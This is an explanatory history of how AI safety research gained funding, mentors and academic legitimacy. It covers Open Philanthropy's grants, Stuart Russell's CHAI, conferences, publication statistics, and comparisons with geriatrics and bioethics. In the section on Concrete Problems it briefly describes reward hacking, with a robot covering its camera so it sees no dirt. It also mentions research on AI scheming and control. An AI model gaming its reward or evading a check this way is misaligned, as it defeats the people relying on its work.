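In early 2014, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Open Philanthropy discussed AI risk with three senior computer scientists: Russell, Dietterich and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. It wanted to know why computer scientists had shown so little interest. They might have studied the arguments and rejected them, or never studied them.

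Several critics responded to the detailed case in Bostrom's book in an online discussion called *The Myth of AI*. Open Philanthropy considered their replies representative of the case against worrying about AI, and found them largely unconvincing. It agreed with Russell that many critics had missed the most compelling arguments. They attacked the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions, when the more serious worry was a machine that faithfully pursued a badly specified goal.

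This suggests that most computer scientists had not looked closely at the subject. But the advisers who helped the funder judge the critics already took the risk seriously, and Karnofsky admitted that the funder might be in an "echo chamber". Some scientists may have had good objections and seen no reason to write them down.

The book probably did more for the subject's fame than for its legitimacy. It gave people outside computer science a reason to worry, but a student could not easily turn a philosopher's scenarios into a machine learning thesis.

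### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute held its conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) says that the institute kept journalists out and that participants could not share each other's remarks without permission. Scientists could therefore attend without publicly endorsing anything. *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a forum post from soon afterwards, lists Musk, Dietterich, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and all three founders of DeepMind among the attendees. Open Philanthropy had paused its own investigation when it heard about the conference, and sent staff to it.

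The resulting open letter called for more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people signed it, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). The accompanying research priorities covered self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and unemployment, with loss of control over advanced systems as one concern among many. This made the letter easy to sign, since even someone who thought superintelligence was nonsense could support most of the list.

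Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how many signatories thought loss of control was worth studying, but it reasoned that there was a case for investing either way. If they did, their support was a reason to take the problem seriously, and if they didn't, signing without comment showed that well-placed experts were not paying attention. That may be sound reasoning for a funder, but the two possibilities have opposite implications for legitimacy, because a student who wanted to write a thesis on loss of control needed an adviser who supported that particular topic.

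The letter influenced at least one public funder. Open Philanthropy understood that Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, contacted Russell partly because of it. Russell then argued for language similar to the Future of Life Institute's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that professors like Russell had more influence over public research agencies than it had expected. It also suspected that the publicity had contributed to a military research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence.

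The official's approach to Russell is one of the few cases in which the effect of legitimacy can be separated from that of money. The official responded to a letter and a professor's reputation, though Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants competition had played any part. But the approach led only to wording in a call for proposals. The foundation's dedicated safety programme came years later and was partly funded by Open Philanthropy.

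In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on threats to human survival, called it a sequel to the "landmark" meeting in Puerto Rico (2017). Several thousand AI researchers signed the Asilomar principles, and other groups published more than a dozen sets of their own.

### Problems a student could work on

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper set out five problems in terms that machine-learning researchers already used:

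- Negative side effects: a cleaning robot breaks a vase because its goal mentions only dirt.
- Reward hacking: the robot covers its camera so that it no longer sees any dirt.
- Scalable oversight: people can check only a small part of what a system does, and it has to learn from that.
- Safe exploration: a system has to try new actions without trying disastrous ones.
- Distributional shift: a system meets situations unlike those in its training.

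*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces several of these problems to older philosophical worries. Scalable oversight, for example, is a modest version of the question of how people could supervise a machine smarter than they are. But a student could study it with existing systems and compare the results with those of other methods. Conferences could publish the work without taking a position on superintelligence.

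Later evidence suggests that this style of writing mattered. Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022 and, as Field reports, found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing, so *Concrete Problems* should have reached people whom Bostrom had not. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, also ran a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016, with support from the 2015 grants competition. Open Philanthropy thought it had helped the field grow.

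### The 25 conversations of 2016

While preparing to make AI a priority, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoke with 25 of them. It did not already have strong relationships with these researchers, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. About three-quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies, and the rest were students or junior researchers.

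Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics among the researchers than expected. A couple were highly sceptical, but most seemed generally supportive of Open Philanthropy's aims. Few had spent much time thinking about the risks, and he thought that AI research, "culturally and institutionally", gave people little incentive to work on them.

If Karnofsky was right, much of the apparent hostility was indifference. A professor might privately find the subject reasonable but ignore it because nobody in the department would reward the work. An open letter or a respected colleague's example could persuade such a professor to take part more easily than one who firmly believed the subject was worthless.

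The sample was small, though, and a few well-known researchers whom Open Philanthropy suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. If all ten researchers who were approached but not interviewed were strong sceptics, then strong sceptics made up about a third of those approached, compared with about 8% of those interviewed. Interviewees may also have been more polite because the interviewer represented a foundation that was about to give away millions of dollars for AI research.

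Dewey's report a year later supports the more optimistic account. Some researchers he had met thought alignment would solve itself as AI improved, others thought the work was overdue, and most were somewhere in between. Finding projects that interested both the researchers and Open Philanthropy had been easier than expected. But Dewey, too, was usually offering money or might do so later.

Karnofsky also thought that spending could damage a field's standing. If a donor promoted lines of research that leading AI scientists had not helped to choose, those scientists might take all risk-focused work less seriously. The risk would have been greater for a donor who tried to expand the field quickly in 2005, with hardly any such scientists involved.

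### Working outside the universities

AI safety researchers did much of their work where academic standing mattered less. They founded their own institutes, took private donations and published on their own forums. Transformer describes how, in the early 2010s, DeepMind offered people interested in alignment more resources and prestige than universities could. This pattern fits a lack of legitimacy, which would have held back university research more than other work.

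But some researchers stayed outside academia because they preferred it. Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences. They gave three reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Only the second reason suggests that they lacked something academia could have given them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considered far too slow for work on the newest models.

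Staying outside academia also made it harder for the field to gain respect. Krueger wrote that some of the bold claims on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, made established academics think its users were ignorant and overconfident. Researchers in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored their conferences and reinvented existing methods. The field was therefore partly responsible for its poor standing, and more money for the same institutions would not necessarily have improved it.

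### The statements of 2023 and the governments

In May 2023 many of the best-known people in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. LeCun considers the risk practically zero.

The public disagreement among the founders of deep learning over the risk of extinction may have helped students more than unanimous support would have. It made the risk an open scientific question that a young researcher could study without first taking a side. The 2015 letter had helped less, because it let people support safety research without mentioning extinction.

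Governments then offered jobs and official recognition. Britain and the United States set up their safety institutes within months of the statement, so a student worried about finding work later could now hope to work for a government. Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report*, an attempt to do for AI what the United Nations' climate panel does for climate science. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the full report in January 2025.

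Official support for the word "safety" did not last. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's events, funding and papers, links the British change to a real shift towards cyber risk. Governments still test dangerous models, but under names that distance the work somewhat from the movement that began it.

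### Surveys and publication counts

No survey asked AI researchers the same question about the standing of safety research before and after these events. Two surveys asked about the future of AI rather than the legitimacy of safety research. The early one, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs, and many respondents gave this a substantial chance of happening within 10 to 40 years. In the later one, which surveyed thousands of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above one in ten.

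Field's survey asked about it more directly, but only about 10% of the 1,090 people contacted replied, and those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply. On a five-point scale, academics' average agreement that technical researchers should be concerned was 3.95, about the same as the whole sample's 3.92. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, too few to explain this result. As in 2016, many researchers approved of work they knew little about. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name, and 63% were equally unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation.

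Publication counts are better evidence because they record what people did. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. About 97% of them appeared at ordinary machine-learning and language-processing conferences. In 2025 they outnumbered papers on AI ethics for the first time.

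The table gives yearly figures from *A genealogy of AI safety*: a separate tally of three of those conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and a count of safety preprints, which researchers post online before any review.

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety preprints | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 0.7% | – | GPT-3 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 351 | – |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 427 | ChatGPT (November) |
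| 2023 | 1.5% | 890 | Extinction statement, first government institutes |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 2,191 | Interim international report |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 3,813 | Full international report |
| 2026 | 8.3%, without NeurIPS | – | – |

Measures of the field's growth depend heavily on how safety is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research trends, includes subjects such as algorithmic fairness. Using this definition, *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 and finds that output grew by 315% over the period, but estimates that safety made up only 2% of AI research. Growth by this measure was well under way before ChatGPT. But the count doesn't show whether the study of catastrophic risk had become respectable, because fairness research already was.

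Even under Silva and Oduro's narrower definition, most of the accepted work resembles ordinary machine learning. Interpretability, attacks meant to expose a model's weaknesses, and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers. Scheming by AI systems, methods for controlling untrustworthy ones, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks together account for 28 of 2,182 papers. Researchers often publish on these four subjects elsewhere, so the count understates their work on them. Still, the count suggests that conferences have accepted the field's methods more readily than its most distinctive worries.

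### Did scientists simply follow AI progress?

The dates give this view a good deal of support. The open letter, *Concrete Problems* and the Asilomar principles had all appeared by early 2017, yet in 2019 the three conferences accepted only nine safety papers out of 2,701. Preprints rose by 22% in 2022 and then more than doubled in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The large increase at conferences came in 2024, as expected given the time needed to write and review papers.

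Some of this work did not need legitimacy, because an engineer could do it without having any opinion about the risk of extinction. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly with human ratings of its answers, a technique that safety researchers had helped to develop. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, preprints on this and related techniques rose from 43 in 2022 to 275 in 2023 and 1,777 in 2025, as the techniques became a standard way to train commercial models.

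AI progress alone explains the early events less well. Russell was discussing the risks with Open Philanthropy in February 2014, and the letter came out almost eight years before ChatGPT. But image and speech recognition were already improving quickly, so specialists may have responded to progress that only they could see, while the rest of the profession responded later, once it was obvious to everyone. Progress would still be the main cause, but people's efforts could have affected how soon the specialists came together.

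More powerful systems should have increased interest in AI's harms generally, but in Silva and Oduro's count, AI ethics stayed at between 5% and 7% of papers while safety's share grew thirteenfold. Ethics was already respectable in 2020, so it had less to gain. Large language models also gave safety researchers much better systems to experiment on. But by the time interest grew, safety already had fellowships, wealthy donors and a list of research problems, which had taken years to build.

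The events of 2022 and 2023 came too close together to separate their effects. Someone who switched to AI safety after trying ChatGPT in December 2022 and someone who switched because of Hinton's warning in May 2023 could both have posted a preprint before the end of 2023.

### Did donors buy credibility?

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the people behind the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities, which support one another: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In the paper's example, a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers posted on the same forums. As members spread through companies, universities and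 policy organisations, their ideas reach the people who make decisions.

Donors can pay for every stage of this. Outsiders may then see forecasts, papers and institutes that seem to confirm one another, without realising that many come from the same circle and depend on the same funders. Ahmed and colleagues credit FTX's money with helping to bring the ideas into the mainstream in 2022. Silva and Oduro attribute the field's political rise to "political and monetary influence", which they argue has drawn attention away from discrimination and other harms that AI already causes. In *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power”*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) apply the criticism to computer science as a whole, arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can be said in its mainstream publications.

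The field's supporters agree with part of this account. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the growth since 2017 to public interest in AI, but much of it to deliberate recruitment, training and infrastructure. 80,000 Hours provides the kind of career advice that Ahmed and colleagues studied, so it has a reason to emphasise the effect of that advice. The two sides mostly disagree about whether these deliberate efforts were a legitimate way to build a science.

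*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) responds to a cruder accusation, that people warn about AI risk to make money. It points out that a niche and unintuitive subject would be an odd choice for anyone seeking donations. This is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Ahmed and colleagues, whose argument applies even if everyone involved is sincere.

The order of events is better evidence against the claim that funders bought these scientists' support. When the letter came out, Open Philanthropy had made no large grants for AI safety, Musk had not yet made his donation, and volunteers still ran the Future of Life Institute. Russell was worried about AI before Open Philanthropy funded his centre. Bengio's case is less clear, because Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal a large grant in 2017, six years before he signed the extinction statement. The grant may have drawn him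 towards the subject, but the long gap makes it less likely that the money bought his opinion.

Safety papers also remained rare at the conferences for years despite increased funding. Open Philanthropy gave far more for technical safety in 2021 than in 2015, yet safety papers were still only 1% of the total in 2022. Training takes time, so some of the later growth was probably a delayed result of this spending. But most of the new papers came from people with no known link to the field's organisations or funders. Of about 2,300 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, only 120 credited Open Philanthropy.

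Critics could answer that those outsiders were following an agenda that donors had already made fashionable, and that governments took advice from the same circle. Paul Christiano, for example, left OpenAI to found a research non-profit and then became head of safety at the American government institute. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes many ties of employment, friendship and marriage within this circle. Government support is therefore not fully independent evidence that the field's ideas are sound. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their materials and let outsiders check their claims, so that the field's standing depends less on personal trust.

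Donors have had a more visible influence on which kinds of safety research are respectable. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why some academics in language processing had taken up interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Researchers who study how people use AI have found it harder to gain a place in the field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which is based on interviews with experts, reports that a paper that needs only computing can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Until recently, the leading companies concentrated on testing models, and it is hard to get methods accepted that those companies don't use. Only about 1% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count studied people, compared with more than 10% of the ethics papers. A student who wants to do such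 research may still have trouble finding an adviser, even though AI safety is now respectable.

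## The Center for Human-Compatible AI and the entry into universities

Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley had money, a senior researcher and academic standing from the start. It began with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, which CHAI announced on 29 August (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). Seven other professors from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan joined as partners. Russell hoped to find doctoral students and postdocs and start training "the researchers who will take this forward" (Conn, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016).

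The centre's main research idea is Russell's proposal to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Programmers usually give a machine a fixed objective, which it pursues even if they left out something important. A machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to let someone switch it off, because that person may know better.

### How Russell came to the subject

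Russell had been asking about the long-term effects of AI for about twenty years. His textbook of the mid-1990s ended with a chapter titled "What if we succeed?", as Chace notes in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop on the question and concluded that most of his colleagues weren't interested. He began campaigning publicly in 2013, at first against autonomous weapons, after Human Rights Watch emailed him, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*. Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty* dates his central idea to a winter evening in 2014, while he was on sabbatical in Paris.

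In 2014 Russell spoke to GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), list four reasons why AI researchers neglected long-term risks. The subject had a reputation as science fiction, experts took warnings as attacks on their field, they had more immediate work to do, and no international body set common standards. A lack of money isn't on the list, although Russell was talking to a possible donor. The notes identify the lack of a technical framework as the key obstacle and suggest bringing about a dozen researchers together for a week or two, then allowing a few years to publish the framework and get some results. Government science agencies might then fund a full programme, but were unlikely to do so earlier.

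That November, Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that machines should be aligned with human values. He drafted the open letter of January 2015, and in March he gave a standing-room-only lecture to physicists in Texas. The interviewer for Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) met him there. In spring 2016 he taught a Berkeley course on human-compatible AI with the roboticist Anca Dragan. The large grant came after all of this, two and a half years after the GiveWell conversation.

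### What the grant added

Open Philanthropy expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it. It also hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would secure the subject's place within machine learning. Russell was a large part of the attraction, because Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks.

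Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant provided about $1.1 million a year. He also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from Britain's Leverhulme Trust. But he had already committed most of that money or soon would, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He had applied to the US National Science Foundation for another $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy considered that competition very difficult and knew of no other donor likely to give much in the near future.

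At Berkeley in 2016, money was probably the binding constraint. Russell had a research idea, colleagues and a reputation, and the centre opened as soon as someone paid for it. This account comes from the donor, which had some reason to think its grant was decisive, but Russell's short list of other funders supports it. The donor was unsure the centre would succeed, and gave a 50% chance that within two years it would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

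Open Philanthropy added $200,000 for students and postdocs in 2019, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019). In January 2021 it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, about $2.4 million a year, to expand research and student training, as Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records. Open Philanthropy gave about 95% of the roughly $18 million that EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists from three funders up to June 2022.

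### The same money in 2010

Open Philanthropy's later fellowship for doctoral students in AI cost about $218,000 per student. At that price, $5.56 million would have paid for about 25 students. It would have funded fewer students for a full degree, because many of those fellows were partway through their degrees when they won the award.

Finding supervisors would have been harder. Of the Berkeley computer scientists who helped found the centre, Dragan had not yet arrived in 2010, but Russell and Pieter Abbeel were already professors there. At four students each, as in the earlier worked example, they could have taken eight students for about $1.7 million. The rest of the money would have had to go to professors with no known interest in the subject. Even the eight students would have had no agreed set of problems to work on, since Russell still considered the lack of one the main obstacle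 four years later.

A donor might have done better to fund work on the framework itself. A two-week meeting of a dozen people costs very little. A grant could also have given Russell time away from teaching, which may have mattered because his idea came to him on a sabbatical. Part of the necessary mathematics already existed in Abbeel's work on apprenticeship learning, in which machines learn from human demonstrations.

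It is less clear that Russell would have accepted. In 2014 he thought there had been a stronger case for putting off the question five to ten years earlier, before progress in AI sped up. A panel of the main American AI association had recently concluded that the technology was too distant to worry about. The full $5.56 million would probably have bought much less in 2010 than in 2016, though a small part of it, spent on the right few people, might have produced the framework a year or two sooner.

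### How long it takes to make a mentor

By September 2020 CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors and about 30 graduate students and postdocs, roughly 25 of them doctoral students (Russell 2020, *Progress Report*). Many of them split their time between safety and other research, which helps explain why the centre had far fewer full-time equivalents in the 2025 headcount.

The table lists former students and postdocs who went on to lead research groups or organisations. Most of the dates come from CHAI's *Our People*.

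| Name | At Berkeley | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | PhD, 2012–2017 | Professor, Stanford |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | PhD, 2013–2018 | Professor, Princeton, from 2020 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | PhD, 2013–2020 | Professor, MIT, from 2021 |
| Karthika Mohan | Postdoc, 2017–2021 | Professor, Oregon State, from 2021 |
| Dan Hendrycks | PhD, 2018–2022 | Director, Center for AI Safety |
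| Adam Gleave | PhD, 2017–2023 | Founder, FAR AI, a safety research organisation |
| Andrea Bajcsy | PhD, finished by 2023 | Professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Erdem Bıyık | Postdoc, 2022–2023 | Professor, University of Southern California, from 2023 |

Sadigh, Fisac and Hadfield-Menell became professors within five years of the centre's opening, but all three had started their doctorates before it opened. Fisac's interest began with Russell's course, which came before the grant, and Sadigh came to the centre from another professor's lab near the end of her degree. Hadfield-Menell became a professor eight years after starting his doctorate, and Fisac seven. Hendrycks and Gleave, who started after the centre opened, finished their doctorates six and seven years after the grant.

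Their own students take longer still. Bıyık did his doctorate under Sadigh at Stanford and became a professor eleven years after she started her own doctorate. Stephen Casper worked at CHAI and then became Hadfield-Menell's doctoral student at MIT. By 2024 he was supervising newcomers himself as a mentor for the ERA Fellowship, which lists him in *2024 Mentors*.

These careers allow a rough check on the growth equation for mentors. In 2020 CHAI had about 2.8 doctoral students per faculty investigator. Its alumni page names 15 former doctoral students, of whom five appear in the table, and those five took about six years on average. Keeping the assumption that 4% of mentors leave each year, the number of mentors would grow by:

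(2.8 × ⅓ ÷ 6) − 4% = 15% − 4% = 11% a year

That is about a third of the 35% annual growth in technical headcount after 2015. The figure is crude because the page leaves out Bajcsy and some graduates probably supervise people inside companies. Still, a field that relied on universities alone would have grown much more slowly than AI safety did.

Six of the 15 went to companies: two each to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, one to Meta and one to the self-driving car firm Cruise. Rohin Shah, one of the two at DeepMind, began his doctorate in 2014 on software that writes other software, became convinced that AI safety mattered, and joined CHAI in his fourth year. He was already a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the centre gave him advisers who worked on the subject, which a stipend could not have done. Daniel Filan, another former student, became a research manager at MATS, so the centre also supplied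 staff to the short fellowships outside universities.

Extra money did not bring in more students. A record six new doctoral students joined Russell and Dragan in autumn 2020, before the renewal. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) counts eight new graduate students from mid-2020 to the end of 2021. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) counts only two, along with three new postdocs, in the year to April 2023. Annual funding from the main donor had more than doubled by then, though these numbers are small and one year may be unusual.

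Russell's own time may have been the limit. That same year he gave hundreds of talks and interviews and met officials from several governments. His reputation made him valuable to the field, but it also meant he had less time for students. Donors can relieve some of the demands on his time. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit, employs an assistant who handles his travel, events and press.

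The centre has also reached people it did not train. Its annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, and CHAI invited about 250 people to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). Just over half of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work as a result, though they were answering questions from CHAI, their host. Berkeley's admissions committee noticed more applicants naming CHAI as a reason to come. As far as the centre knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk about misaligned AI.

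### Fellowships for students elsewhere

The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship had no founding professor and paid doctoral students wherever they studied. By 2021 it offered a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition, for up to five years.

| Class | Fellows | Total award | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1.2 million | over 180 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2.3 million | over 175 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2.3 million | over 380 |
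| 2021 | 4 | $1.0 million | about 400 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1.8 million | not published |

Applications more than doubled between 2018 and 2021, but the number of fellows declined. The funder was giving far more to AI safety by then, so it could have afforded a larger class. It also welcomed applicants who already had funding and planned regular gatherings for the fellows. The fellowship was partly meant to build a community and draw attention to the long-term effects of AI.

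The first fellows were strong students with mainstream interests. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) lists Noam Brown, who had built the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison, a founding member of the project that built the Go program AlphaGo. Aditi Raghunathan worked on making machine learning provably reliable, which is closer to safety. None of the seven profiles mentions CHAI.

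Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022) lists eleven fellows, at least six of whom had studied, worked or interned at CHAI, or soon would. One of the six, Lauro Langosco, had moved on to a doctorate at Cambridge with David Krueger, who also supervised another fellow, Usman Anwar. The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the fellowships. The programme could fund students anywhere, but it had come to draw heavily on the few professors who already supervised AI safety research.

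It is hard to say how many fellows stayed in the field, partly because Open Philanthropy let them decide for themselves which research would be most valuable. Gleave clearly stayed, but he was in the fifth year of his doctorate at CHAI when he won the award, so his case is better evidence of the centre's influence than of the fellowship's.

### Government calls for proposals

Events roughly followed the order that Russell described in 2014. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, with 51 participants and NSF funding. Four months later, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. Projects could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, enough to employ several students, whereas the median grant in the 2015 competition was $125,000.

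NSF tried to keep out work that had only been relabelled as safety research. Applicants had to define precisely what safety meant for their system and plan how to test it. The call excluded projects in which safety was only a by-product of better performance, as well as defences against attackers. It did cover systems that competently pursue the wrong objective, which is close to Russell's main concern.

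NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, and the grants went mostly to researchers from neighbouring engineering fields. Several projects concern robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems, and one deals mainly with power networks. Only two focus on generative AI, including a Harvard project on its near-term and long-term safety. Many of these researchers already had students, labs and an interest in reliability, so they could start work quickly without a centre like CHAI. The grants probably led few of them to study the risks that worried Russell.

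It is still unclear whether they will stay. The last deadline was in January 2024 and NSF has since archived the call, but some of the projects may run until 2027 or later. When the grants end, their students will need other funding or a professor willing to continue the work.

More recent funding calls have the same difficulty. Britain's Alignment Project made its first awards too recently for anyone to know how many of the winners will stay in the field. In the United States, DARPA and NSF have planned AI Forge, a programme open only to universities. Granted AI, a company that follows research funding, expected the programme's grants to be $750,000 to $3 million for projects lasting up to one year. A professor could use such a grant to pay existing students or buy computing, but couldn't safely promise a newcomer five years of support.

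### Choosing an eminent professor

Open Philanthropy chose Russell because he was already eminent and convinced of the risk from AI. A grant to someone like that is likely to produce a respected centre, so CHAI's success is weak evidence of what the same money would do for a less famous professor, or for a famous one who doubted the risk. It shows that money could help a senior researcher who was already interested build a group that trained others, but not that money could persuade a researcher to become interested.

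If the funder was right that nobody of comparable seniority was as focused on the risks, it had no obvious recipient for a second $5.5 million grant in 2016. Finding recipients has since become easier, because some of CHAI's graduates are now professors at Stanford, Princeton and MIT.

The closest comparison is the 2017 grant to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal. Bengio was at least as eminent as Russell, but he did not sign the statement on extinction until six years later. If most famous scientists take that long to commit, a donor who funds them in the hope that they will become convinced of the risk should expect much slower results than Russell's.

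## What money did for other young fields

Other young fields offer more evidence than Russell's centre does on whether money can create mentors and legitimacy where both are missing. Around the time it made AI a priority, Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Luke Muehlhauser to look for cases. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he described eight fields and movements, which he chose partly because they resembled AI safety in mid-2016. He concluded that donors had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

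Muehlhauser studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases much faster. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and he warned that his impressions of the shorter cases were more likely to be wrong. He also needed fields with good written histories, which successful fields are more likely to have, so "often" can't be turned into a success rate.

### Geriatrics

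By the early 1980s, American geriatrics, the medical care of old people, had its own journals, textbooks and professional societies, but the field was small for a country with a large generation approaching old age. The John A. Hartford Foundation left its other areas to concentrate almost entirely on geriatrics.

A medical school needs teachers before it can train geriatricians, and Hartford paid to train both. It funded new centres, doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, retraining for mid-career faculty, and courses for doctors, nurses and social workers. The foundation and its grantees also worked to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. By 2012 Hartford had made 560 grants worth $451 million, or about $15 million a year.

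Muehlhauser had little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without Hartford. But some of the grants had disappointing results, and he found it hard to judge how efficient the spending was. His main source was Norman Volk, the foundation's former chair, who had an obvious interest in crediting the foundation.

Hartford's success suggests that a donor can enlarge a field's teaching capacity if it has decades to do so and a profession to recruit from. Hartford could retrain experienced doctors, but AI safety had no such profession in 2005. Nobody disputed that the retrained doctors would be needed. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Norman Volk, April 1, 2016* (2016), Volk said it was clear by the 1980s that ageing baby boomers would have a large effect on the health system. AI safety also had no licensing exam that could be used to make universities teach it. Hartford's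 average yearly spending was about seven times the combined budgets of MIRI and FHI shortly before 2015.

### Two fields that grew on small budgets

Bioethics cost much less. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants and scandals over experiments on patients raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took up those questions, and foundations funded places for them to work.

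The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, opened in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller family and foundation, among others. Its founders expected at most five staff and a budget below $500,000 a year, but by the end of the 1970s it had 15 staff and an annual budget of nearly $1 million. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation gave $1.35 million to start an institute at Georgetown University. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimated that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

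Bioethics gained standing quickly. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. The share of hospitals with an ethics committee rose from about 4% in a 1983 survey to 60% in 1985. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, whose history of bioethics appears in the footnotes Open Philanthropy published with the study, thought the field would probably have been "stillborn" without money from foundations and federal agencies. It survived even though most of the large foundations stopped giving regularly after the 1980s.

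Bioethicists won this standing by advising government commissions and courts, not by persuading doctors. When a US senator proposed a commission on medical ethics in 1968, the heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard called the idea an insult to the country's doctors. But commissions and courts needed advice, and the new institutes had people ready to give it. One scholar at the Georgetown institute wrote most of an influential government report on research with human subjects and also co-wrote the textbook that medical schools adopted.

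According to Baker, a historian whom Muehlhauser quotes, European medical societies kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists remained much less important there than in the United States. European bioethicists may also have had less money, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of demand. But it suggests that the American institutes would have achieved less if doctors had already been answering ethical questions.

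AI safety had no equivalent of those commissions and courts before 2015, and governments did not ask for the field's advice in large numbers until 2023. Bioethics also needed little new technical work, so a trained philosopher could start writing about transplants at once.

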